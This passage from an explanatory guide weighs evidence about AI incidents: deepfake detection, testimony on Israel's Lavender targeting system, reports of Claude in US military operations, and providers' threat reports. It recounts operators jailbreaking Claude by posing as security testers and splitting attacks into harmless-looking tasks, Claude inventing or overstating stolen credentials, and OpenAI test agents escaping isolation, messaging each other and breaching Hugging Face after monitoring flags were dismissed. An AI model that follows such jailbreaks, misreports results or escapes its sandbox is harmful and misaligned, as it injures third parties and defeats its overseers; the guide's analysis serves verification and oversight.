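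Nor should anyone read a tool's "87% confidence" as an 87% chance that the file is fake. The score can't take account of how many fakes are in the pile unless somebody supplies that number. (An incident database may not accept a detector result alone.)

### Looking for what doesn't fit

The second method relies on people, who look and listen for details that wouldn't occur in a real scene or voice. When a crude imitation of Biden's voice appeared in 2023, the Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake played it to native speakers of American English, who immediately noticed the wrong vowel in "patriot". Investigators also go through video frame by frame to check whether the speaker's face matches the emotion in the words.

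The strongest evidence that a video has been manipulated is the original footage, because comparing the two leaves little room for dispute. StopFake showed that a deepfake of a Ukrainian general used a real video of him from the year before, with a false face and voice laid over it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* notes that fact-checkers can often rebut a video this way, but that audio-only clips are consistently harder to rebut.

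An oddity is weaker evidence of AI generation when there is no original to compare it with. Compression produces glitches in real footage, and a hostage who reads a script under duress may sound unnatural. Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money online for food, of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, but cheap textiles often carry misspelled English.

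A real inconsistency may also be evidence of a fake made without AI. In October 2023 Israel released what it presented as Hamas radio chatter about the explosion at al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza. Arab journalists questioned the dialect and accents, and Channel 4 News concluded that the dialogue was probably two recordings spliced together. If Channel 4 was right, somebody faked the conversation, but recording it as AI misuse would be wrong.

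Finding nothing odd in a clip is now very weak evidence that it is authentic, because generators make fewer visible mistakes every year. Gregory described telling communities to look harder at images as "a terrible set of guidance".

### Watermarks and signed metadata

Some companies mark what their tools produce. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but matching software can read. Google introduced it in 2023, and OpenAI began a similar programme in 2026. C2PA, an industry standard, instead attaches metadata that lists a file's origin and edit history, with a digital signature that shows later tampering.

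A watermark is usually strong evidence that a particular company's tool handled the file. In October 2026, a video circulated of a police officer and a mother bear freeing a cub from a motorway barrier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) concluded that it was fake because OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark. But a watermark may not show how much the AI did, because sharpening a genuine photograph with an AI tool can leave the same mark as generating the whole scene.

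The checking software can also be wrong. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The sample is small, and some of the posters may have been mistaken about their own files, but a fact-checker who trusted the tool could have falsely accused a politician.

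A missing watermark is very weak evidence that an image is not AI-generated. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X. The SynthID check found a watermark in 36 of them (18%) and in none of the images that weren't AI-made. The earliest watermarked images dated from 25 April 2026, so some of the unmarked GPT-Image-2 images may predate the watermarking scheme. Taken at face value, these rates mean that if an image initially has a 50% chance of being AI-generated, failing to find a watermark lowers that chance to about 45%.

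Forgers can also choose a tool that leaves no mark. Open-source models won't carry these disclosures, according to Microsoft's report. A company's detector may even miss images from its own model. *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse* (Sarwar, 2026) describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to identify more than half of the pictures from Meta's Muse Image model after they were cropped.

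Signed metadata is more useful for showing that a file is genuine than for showing that it is fake. If a device signs a voice message or video while recording it, a forger would have to defeat the signature or use the device to record a fake as it plays. Few people in a conflict own such a device, and platforms often strip metadata, so a missing signature shouldn't count against a file.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

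Because automatic tests fail so often, difficult files need people who know why the tests fail. Newsrooms can apply to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force through an online form. The Force selects cases that could do serious harm, mostly from fact-checkers and local journalists with little access to detection tools. Its manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN in 2024 that it was less likely to take a request from The New York Times, which can do its own analysis. The Force then had 15 teams and about 40 experts in video, images, sound or local context.

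More than one team may examine a file. WITNESS then explains the findings to the fact-checker in plain language, including anything about the file that made the tests less reliable. It uses graded phrases such as "very likely fake" or "inconclusive", and anlen and Wojciak argue against bare labels like "real" and "fake". Gregory advises anyone publishing a result to give the technical confidence, say 85%, explain the remaining 15%, and show what reporting fills the gap.

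WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* covers about two years of cases, of which 64% were audio, 31% video and 5% images. Some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give a reliable result in 36% of cases. Fewer cases may have ended without an answer, because in 33% the experts also used other methods, such as metadata analysis or tracking the accounts involved, which could settle a case when the tools gave conflicting results.

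Some of the hardest files to test come from conflicts. In Sudan, a leaked walkie-talkie transmission seemed to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. The detection tools had not been trained on radio audio, so the analysts reported low confidence, and anlen (2025) writes in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* that "no answer was better than a bad one". Tests on the commander's voice message could easily be just as inconclusive. Many video detectors look for faces, but in June 2025 the Force received footage of an Israeli strike in Tehran that showed no faces and was itself a recording of a monitor playing CCTV.

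#### When the experts disagreed

In April 2023 an opposition leader in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released a 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "machine-generated". A second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, came out three days later. The Force arranged three separate tests for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023).

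| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Human review, then its own detector | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of the minister's speeches | Matched at first, then drifted, possibly because of noise | Authentic |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Detectors and human experts | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

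The three teams disagreed about the first clip because they interpreted its poor sound differently. Reality Defender took the lost words as a sign that voice-conversion software had failed to reproduce them, while the other two teams thought noise might explain what they heard. A fair record would list the first clip as unresolved and the second as probably genuine.

DeepMedia's verdict on the second clip also shows why a forensic finding needs a date. The company's chief executive argued that it would be extremely difficult for any current text-to-speech system to produce the clip's southern Indian accent so well. That was reasonable in 2023, but an analyst who made the same argument about a new clip today would be relying on the limits of three-year-old software.

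### Genuine recordings dismissed as AI

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Gregory said in March 2026 that a third of the cases reaching the Force involved such dismissals, with people flatly denying that an event had happened.

After a US strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026). The accounts had some reason for distrust, since the Iranian state has long called evidence of its own violence fabricated. That record is evidence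 about the state's general honesty, but the photograph itself could still be checked.

Experiments suggest that politicians can benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five studies with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants saw a real political scandal, as video or text, and then a randomly chosen response from the politician. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, reports that false claims of misinformation won support from voters of different parties but were less effective against video.

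Video may have become more vulnerable to false claims that it is fake. In an online experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), people watched video of a potentially scandalous incident involving a politician, then read either the politician's apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability higher after the false claim than after the apology. But an apology admits the act, so the result doesn't show that a false denial works better than saying nothing.

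Ordinary viewers can also mistake real media for AI-generated media, even when nobody urges them to. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found a systematic bias towards this error on a Reddit forum where people judge suspicious images and videos together.

Showing that a recording is genuine is harder than showing that it is fake, because one clear trace of manipulation can prove a fake, but no single test can rule out manipulation. Sometimes the scene is persuasive evidence that a recording is genuine. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, the footage showed several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter. The northern brigade commander's voice message has no scene to examine, so investigators would need evidence from outside the file. If a soldier's phone held a copy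 that arrived on the morning of the strike, the claim that the commander's enemies made the message a week later would be very hard to sustain.

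## Insiders and anonymous sources on military targeting

A member of the crew that launched the drone in the invented strike could say whether anybody was steering it, whereas wreckage, video and forensic software can only narrow the possibilities. Armed forces keep their targeting software secret, so most of what the public knows about it comes from people who used it and spoke to reporters anonymously.

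The most detailed example is Israel's use of two programs in Gaza, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. According to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, the Gospel helps create target profiles of fixed objects such as buildings, and Lavender does the same for people.

### Six officers and their figures

+972 Magazine and Local Call, two sister news sites, reported on the Gospel in late 2023. They had spoken to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, according to CounterVortex's *Israel uses AI to expand Gaza targeting*, and also used Palestinian testimony, data from Gaza and official statements. In April 2024 the same two sites revealed Lavender. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets for assassination. The report's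 main claims were these:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.
- In the first weeks of the war the army relied on it almost completely.
- An officer would normally spend about 20 seconds on a marked person, just to check that the target was male.
- Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.
- Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men so that the air force could bomb them once they were at home with their families.

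Fortune (2024) repeated the story but said it could not verify the accounts. It added that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

Some of these claims rest on fewer than six officers. Abraham attributes the 20 seconds to "one source", who was describing a personal routine. That account is strong evidence of how long the officer took, but weak evidence for other units. Officer B., whose account Common Dreams repeats, described his own checks and explained that errors arose when a marked man had passed his phone to somebody else, which someone who worked with the system every day could know first-hand.

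An officer who knows that there are 37,000 names, or that 10% of them are wrong, must have seen an internal count or evaluation or heard about one from a colleague, because approving targets one at a time doesn't reveal those figures. "First-hand involvement" describes the officers' work with the system and doesn't show how they knew the figures.

If both figures are right and the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This isn't an estimate of how many people died by mistake, because the report doesn't claim that the air force attacked everyone on the list.

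The Guardian published the story on the same day as +972, which made it look like two investigations. The Washington Times (2024) wrote of "a pair of news reports". But +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the second article was mostly circular reporting on this point. It still had some value because another newsroom had examined the material and put questions to the military.

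### What the military accepts and what it disputes

Before Lavender became public, the Israeli military advertised its use of AI. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claims that it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time and that the Gospel had helped it find enemy fighters faster while reducing civilian casualties.

In April 2024 the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that it had no AI that identified militants or tried to predict who was one. It said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. That June the IDF (2024) published a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, that names both Habsora and Lavender. According to the statement, Habsora, first used in an operation in 2021, suggests physical objects for an analyst to research, while Lavender organises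 information about members of armed groups and "complements existing processes" for telling them apart from civilians.

| Question | The officers' account | The IDF's position | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the army use both tools? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| What is Lavender? | An AI program that marks suspected militants | A database that cross-references intelligence | Disputed |
| Could its output alone justify a strike? | In practice, nearly, in the first weeks | The rules forbid it | Disputed; neither side has published records |
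| How closely did people check? | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | An analyst assesses the intelligence and an authorised officer approves the target | Disputed; no times or rejection rates |
| Did software launch attacks by itself? | No, a person authorised each one | No | Agreed |

The last row matters because much of the IDF's statement denies that its tools "autonomously select" targets. The officers had said that people approved targets, but far too quickly, so the IDF was denying a stronger charge than the one they made. Headlines had suggested that stronger charge. The subheading on Abraham's article carefully mentions "little human oversight", but the headline calls Lavender a machine "directing" the bombing.

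It is unclear how much of the dispute over the word "database" is about facts. If the database contains a score for how likely each person is to be a militant, it does much of what the officers described, whatever the army calls it. The army's long statement doesn't mention scores, and saying whether the database contains them would be more useful than another general denial.

On human control, the IDF mostly describes its procedures, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts can be true, since the rules can require an independent check that officers complete in 20 seconds. Similarly, the Turkish official explained his forces' rules for the Kargu-2 but never showed how anybody had used the drone in Libya.

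A hundred analysts working twelve-hour days would need about a month to review 37,000 names at an hour each. At 20 seconds each, they would need about two hours. The army must know how many people did this work and how many names they reviewed, and those figures would help show how long they spent on each.

The share of names that officers rejected would be better still. If the 10% error rate is right, 100 of every 1,000 people marked were marked in error. If officers rejected only five of those 1,000 names, at least 95 errors got past them, and "rubber stamp" would be a fair description. If they rejected 150, the check was probably real. In December 2026 the IDF had still not disclosed how often officers overrode the tools, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026).

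For now, an incident record can state without hedging that the army used both tools. The AI Incident Database's *Lavender* page describes Lavender as "reportedly used" to help identify people for targeting, which is unnecessarily cautious because the IDF has published this on its own website. Claims about how much the army relied on the tools do need that caution.

### What came out later

Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised the design of four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza, concluding that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Gaza*, the statement it issued with the assessment, the organisation acknowledged that it couldn't document when, where or how extensively the army had used them. Its work therefore doesn't independently support the 20-second figure.

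The number of civilian deaths the army would accept has better support. In Washington Post reporting carried by the NZ Herald, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, said that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. For the current war, the report cites Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, which put the figure at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. That is close to the 15 to 20 in the Lavender story. The match may be good corroboration, or some of the same soldiers may have supplied both figures. Outsiders can't tell which because the soldiers are anonymous.

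In a January 2025 reply to a New York Times investigation, the IDF wrote that its regulations may change which level of command can approve attacks and may require higher approval when expected civilian harm passes certain thresholds. It said commanders still judge each strike individually. The reply confirms that the IDF uses numerical thresholds, or something close to them, but does not confirm any particular number.

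The largest addition came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor and produced by the Guardian. The title is the army's acronym for expected civilian deaths. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Adding these 24 to the earlier six and seven could count some people twice, because the directors also say they had already published some of the testimony in their news reports. The film probably includes new sources, but nobody outside the production can tell how many.

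The bigger change was that the Guardian says it compared the testimony with leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources, according to i24NEWS. Documents are harder to invent than anecdotes, and they don't change as memories can. But readers who haven't seen them have to trust the Guardian's description of how they match the testimony, and would want to know whether the documents cover the length of the targeting checks or only the casualty estimates.

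The IDF argues that the interviews deal mainly with early intelligence work and reveal little about the later approval of strikes, when lawyers and other specialists are involved. This objection is sensible and would also apply to the testimony of the six officers of 2024. The Guardian answers that some of its witnesses took part in several stages, including final approval. Labelling each statement with the stage its speaker saw would largely settle this without identifying anybody.

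The military says it never planned or authorised a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians. A single authentic strike file could disprove this, but no single file could prove or disprove that officers "relied" on Lavender.

#### Would the bombing have happened anyway?

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) addresses the fifth claim element, what difference the AI made, by arguing that AI enabled the Israeli army to overcome a shortage of approved targets. The article cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The army's chief, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets. By day 35, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more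 than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

The claim that AI "made it possible" goes further than the evidence. The shortage of targets supports the claim, but in the same account Netanyahu replies "I don't care about targets" and tells the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed on a similar scale with worse target lists, or none. The pace of the bombing doesn't settle the question either. The army averaged 750 targets a day over the first two days and about 430 over the first 35, so it bombed fastest when it was presumably working through targets it already had. AI plausibly let the bombing continue for longer, and it may have changed which families died.

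### Commercial models in American operations

The American reports concern general-purpose models that anyone can subscribe to. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the US military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military reportedly had access through Palantir, a data company. Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation, and the Pentagon did not comment.

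The second element of the claim therefore rests on unnamed people, and there is almost no information on the third. Planners might have used Claude to choose a landing site or to summarise Spanish-language news. The phrase "used in the operation" covers both, but a reader who has just seen the words "Maduro raid" will tend to imagine the first.

More people went on the record about the war with Iran, which began at the end of February. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly in March that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift data and that humans made the final decisions on what to shoot. He didn't say which model did what.

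Much of the targeting went through Project Maven, which Palantir runs. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes Maven as computer vision that finds and identifies targets in satellite images, video and radar data, and notes that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it. A language model such as Claude is a different kind of software added to this older system, so "AI found the target" could be true of Maven's image recognition even if Claude was not involved.

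Several people have put numbers on the change, and it is worth asking how each would know:

- **Shyam Sankar**, Palantir's technology chief, in an interview excerpted by Democracy Now!, said that planning about a thousand targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks.
- **An unnamed official** told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, that the technology had taken the US from under a hundred targets a day to a thousand, and that language models raised this to as many as five thousand, according to a repost on the site techyes.
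- **Emelia Probasco**, a researcher at Georgetown University, said an army corps had done with 20 people a task that took more than 2,000 in Iraq, The Decoder reports from Wall Street Journal coverage.
- **Pierre Vandier**, a French admiral at NATO, said in the same coverage that the number of targets AI can nominate is "just skyrocketing". He had been talking about tracking Russian tankers, so some of his "targets" may be ships that nobody means to attack.

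Taken literally, Sankar's figures imply that one planner is 1,200 to 2,400 times as productive as in 2003. He presumably left out the analysts who collected the intelligence and the lawyers and commanders who reviewed it. If he counted them, very little checking must remain. He gave his name, but he sells the product and so has a commercial interest in reporting a high ratio.

Of the four statements, only the unnamed official's attributes a specific increase to language models. It describes what the system can do in a day, while techyes reports that a thousand targets were actually struck on the war's first day.

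#### The school in Minab

One of those first-day strikes hit the primary school in Minab. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the blogger benvanroo recalls that within days people were asking whether Claude had picked it. He had estimated Claude's contribution to Maven's accuracy at 5–8%, but that is an outsider's guess and shouldn't enter an incident record as a measurement.

The best evidence on what went wrong comes from the US investigation. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, investigators found two central failures: somebody missed an intelligence analyst's note, and systems did not exchange data. The site had once been part of a naval base, but public listings showed it as a school.

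Neither failure requires a language model. Old data and an unread note could have killed those children in 2003. But the two failures mainly explain why nobody took the school off the list, and they leave open what put it there. To connect Claude with the strike, investigators would need Maven's record for that target: which component nominated it, from what data, and who approved it. No named official has tied the model to the school, and the press reports that place Claude in the targeting system don't do so either. (Anthropic's own logs, if it has any for classified work, would be a different kind of evidence.)

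### How well the reporting handled its sources

Good practice for a reporter using a confidential source is to describe the source's position, check the account against independent material, ask about the source's motive and seek a reply from the accused.

The Lavender report describes its sources' positions more clearly than most coverage of Claude does. It identifies them as "intelligence officers who used AI to generate targets", so a reader can judge what they could have seen. "People familiar with the matter" is less informative because it could mean a pilot, a Palantir salesman or an official who had read a memo. Abraham's report would have been stronger if it had stated, for each figure, how many of the six sources supplied it and how they knew.

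Both cases are weakest on independent verification. The 2024 report cited a 2021 book in which a "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, argued for a machine that could generate thousands of targets in wartime. The book makes the story more plausible because it shows that a very senior officer wanted something like Lavender, but it was written before the war and so isn't evidence of how officers behaved in it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives full access to its systems.

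Witnesses' motives deserve more attention than they have had. Abraham and Szor say some of their witnesses felt guilt or shame, and others took pride in their work. They chose not to dwell on this in the film, to keep the victims at its centre. That is a decent reason, but the omission matters because these motives could distort testimony about AI in particular. A proud officer may exaggerate the system's capabilities, while a guilty one may exaggerate its role in decisions because that makes him seem less responsible for the killing. One of the soldiers in the 2024 report, quoted in the London Review of Books, said that "the machine did it coldly".

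An officer who admits to approving a bombing after 20 seconds is describing what may be a war crime, and people seldom invent evidence against themselves. Courts give such admissions extra weight for that reason. An anonymous admission carries less weight because a speaker whom nobody can identify expects fewer consequences.

The interviewing seems to have been sound. Abraham told journalists in Venice that the team asked officers to describe what they did and sketch how the systems worked, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Open questions like these are less likely to suggest an answer than "Did the AI decide?"

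The Guardian gave the IDF a right of reply in 2024 by sending it questions, which it answered, though it couldn't examine evidence from people it couldn't identify. In 2026 the military first responded the day after the film's premiere, working from published excerpts. Three days later its spokesman was still inviting the filmmakers to show it the whole film, according to Israel National News' *IDF Spokesman slams film* (2026). Showing an accused army a finished film might help it trace the witnesses. Sending a written list of the specific allegations before the premiere would have carried less risk and allowed a proper answer. The IDF did give a detailed answer on 1 October.

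### Whether to accept anonymous testimony at all

The danger to witnesses is a strong argument for accepting anonymous testimony here. The film's witnesses feared that Israel would retaliate, and the filmmakers recorded them at night and altered their faces and voices. i24NEWS has since reported that Netanyahu called for a comprehensive investigation of the participants. The other argument is that this testimony has no substitute, because Israel hasn't opened its systems to outsiders. A rule against unnamed witnesses would leave the army's own statement as the only evidence.

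On 11 September 2026, the IDF objected that nobody could verify who the film's witnesses were, whether they had served, or in what role. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports that by 1 October the IDF was calling them junior intelligence personnel. It may have worked that out from the film, but it can't easily argue both that the witnesses may never have served and that they were too junior to know. In its first objection, the IDF also overlooked that the reporters could have checked identities and service records without publishing them, though readers have no way to check the reporters' work.

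The objection that leaks are selective is harder to answer. Witnesses decide what to reveal, reporters decide what to use, and officers who found Lavender careful and useful had little reason to meet Abraham. The directors had also firmly concluded that the killing was intentional and that Israel's campaign was a genocide. This doesn't make any officer's statement false, but it does make the 24 witnesses a poor basis for estimating how most officers behaved. Testimony from an officer who spent an hour on each name would be important evidence, even if the interview was dull.

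Governments also leak selectively. When the Washington Post reported on Israel's AI tools, an unnamed Israeli intelligence official told the paper that the tools made no decisions autonomously, according to The Jerusalem Post. He risked much less by talking than the six officers did, and anyone who discounts them for their anonymity should discount him as well.

A workable compromise would be for someone outside the newsroom to check the witnesses. The UN's Libya panel keeps sensitive evidence in secure archives, and a newspaper could do something similar by having a retired judge confirm each witness's identity, unit and dates of service, and examine any leaked documents. The judge would then publish a short statement of how many witnesses supported each claim and which stage of the process they had seen. Sources would have to trust one more person, and some would refuse, but the public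 would at least learn how many of the remaining officers had described the 20-second check.

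## AI companies' logs and threat reports

Nobody outside the Israeli army can count how many names its officers rejected. With a commercial chatbot, a private company holds the equivalent record: what the user typed, what the model answered and, if the model could operate other software, the commands it issued. Several AI companies now publish threat reports, which are accounts of hostile activity they have detected, often on their own services. (Courts can also obtain individual chat logs, and some laws oblige companies to report serious incidents.)

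AI companies' logs are often the best evidence that AI was involved and of what it did, which are the second and third claim elements. They are weaker evidence of who was typing and of what happened to the victim.

### What a provider can see

| Record | What it can help establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | That several accounts belong to one customer | Names and cards may be stolen |
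| Network data, such as IP addresses | Where a connection seems to come from | A VPN or a hijacked computer hides the real origin |
| Prompts | What the user asked for, and in what language | Users lie about who they are and why they are asking |
| Outputs | What the model wrote | The model may report successes that never happened |
| Tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software | What the model tried to do, and when | A command may fail, or its recorded result may be false |

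A provider's logs don't cover what its customers do with a rival's chatbot, or what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A careful criminal may therefore never appear in a threat report, and a count of published cases mostly measures which companies look for misuse and choose to write about it.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known threat report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The group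 targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

In outline, the campaign worked like this:

1. The operators chose a target and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm testing its defences.
2. A program they had built divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless by itself, and gave them to several copies of Claude.
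3. Claude surveyed the target's network and looked for weaknesses. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected and tested login details, and a person authorised their use to go deeper into the network.
5. Claude sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence, and a person decided how much to take.

#### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

According to Anthropic, the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. The company inferred this from the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At the peak of the operation, the group sent thousands of requests at a rate of several per second. That is too fast for a person typing, so it is strong evidence that software sent the requests. It is weaker evidence of who or what chose each step, because the operators' own program tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase.

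The percentage also depends on what is counted, and Anthropic doesn't define the unit. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of working time in these examples is roughly 1% to 14%, yet Anthropic estimates human effort at 10–20%. The human share might be close to zero if measured by commands, and would be 100% if measured by choices of target. The time people spent building the program presumably doesn't count as "tactical" work.

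An incident record can fairly state that Claude did most of the hands-on work, but it should label the 80–90% figure as the company's estimate.

Anthropic also disclosed that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. This disclosure makes the report more believable because it makes the operation look less impressive. It also means that a log entry saying Claude stole a password proves only that Claude wrote those words. Somebody has to examine the victim's system to learn whether the password works. Anthropic doesn't describe how it confirmed the handful of intrusions. It says its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, but doesn't explain how they guarded against the same fault.

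#### Who was behind it

A provider can often show that a set of accounts belongs to one operator, but it usually needs outside intelligence to show who employs that operator. Anthropic's full report calls the group "Chinese state-sponsored" without giving a confidence level or any supporting evidence, such as working hours, language or links to a group that other investigators already follow. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the company made the attribution with "high confidence", but readers can't judge whether that confidence was justified without seeing the evidence.

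GTG-1002 is Anthropic's own label for a group. Malpedia, a research catalogue of malware, lists 37 such labels for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The numbering helps readers follow a group across the company's reports. But other investigators can't match GTG-1002 to a group in their own files unless Anthropic publishes details that they could also have seen.

#### The missing indicators

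When the espionage report came out, security researchers made the related complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces that defenders can search for in their own systems, such as IP addresses, web domains and the hashes of malicious files, and reports on hacking groups usually include them. Anthropic also withheld the victims' names, the number of accounts, the prompts and the exact number of successful intrusions.

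The report partly addresses this criticism. Anthropic wrote that it had shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some people who needed the details may have had them. The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools. A hash of such a tool would be of little use because it would also match copies used by legitimate security testers.

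That reply doesn't cover IP addresses or dates. With those, a company that Anthropic had never contacted could have checked whether the same attackers had visited its servers, and a match would have been the first outside corroboration. Publishing them might have taught the attackers how Anthropic caught them, but that matters less after a few months, when the attackers have moved to new servers. It would be even better if a victim publicly confirmed that its own records show an intrusion on the dates in Anthropic's logs.

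The logs make AI involvement close to certain, because Anthropic is unlikely to have invented a case in which outsiders tricked its own product. There is good evidence for the outline of what Claude did, but only the company's word for the state's role. Anthropic argues that Claude let a few people work on a scale typical of national intelligence services. But it also alleges that a state was behind the group, and a state could have hired more people. Claude probably saved labour, but nobody has shown that any of the victims would have escaped without it.

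### How an OpenAI report compares

In 2026 OpenAI reported on a Chinese operation that had used ChatGPT to create material opposing data centres. According to PC Gamer, networks of fake accounts posted this material as cartoons and short phrases on sites such as X and Facebook, along with false rumours of an OpenAI data leak.

| | Anthropic on GTG-1002 | OpenAI on the data-centre campaign |
|---|---|---|
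| Evidence for the attribution | None published | Prompts with wording "consistent with" people associated with China's public security system |
| Effect | "A handful" of intrusions at unnamed organisations | Category One, the bottom of the six-step Breakout Scale for influence operations |
| Stated limits | Sees only the use of Claude; the model made up some results | Cannot determine why the operators chose an American model |
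| What outsiders might check | Little | Posts on public platforms |

OpenAI's evidence for the attribution is thin. A contractor, a retired policeman or a good mimic could use the same vocabulary, and the phrase "consistent with" doesn't rule any of them out. But OpenAI gives its reason, so readers can discount it, which they couldn't do with a bare assertion. The Breakout Scale rating is useful for the fifth claim element because it keeps people from assuming that a batch of AI-made cartoons changed public opinion.

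The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because an influence operation has to be public to work, while a hacked company may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Outsiders inside the logs

A threat report would be stronger evidence if someone independent had read the logs. The best example so far of such a review followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using other software. Nobody told the agents to break in, so the incident doesn't count as AI misuse, but outsiders then examined the logs much as they might in a misuse case.

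The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a secret code, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI server, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

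#### Holding the logs and reading them

OpenAI had records of all this and overlooked what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals, and the technical report by OpenAI gives dates:

- In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that it should not have had.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
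- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

If a company finds no misuse in its logs, that is weak evidence that there was none. One provider didn't notice for days that hundreds of its own agents were attacking another company, so it could also miss a single customer with a stolen credit card.

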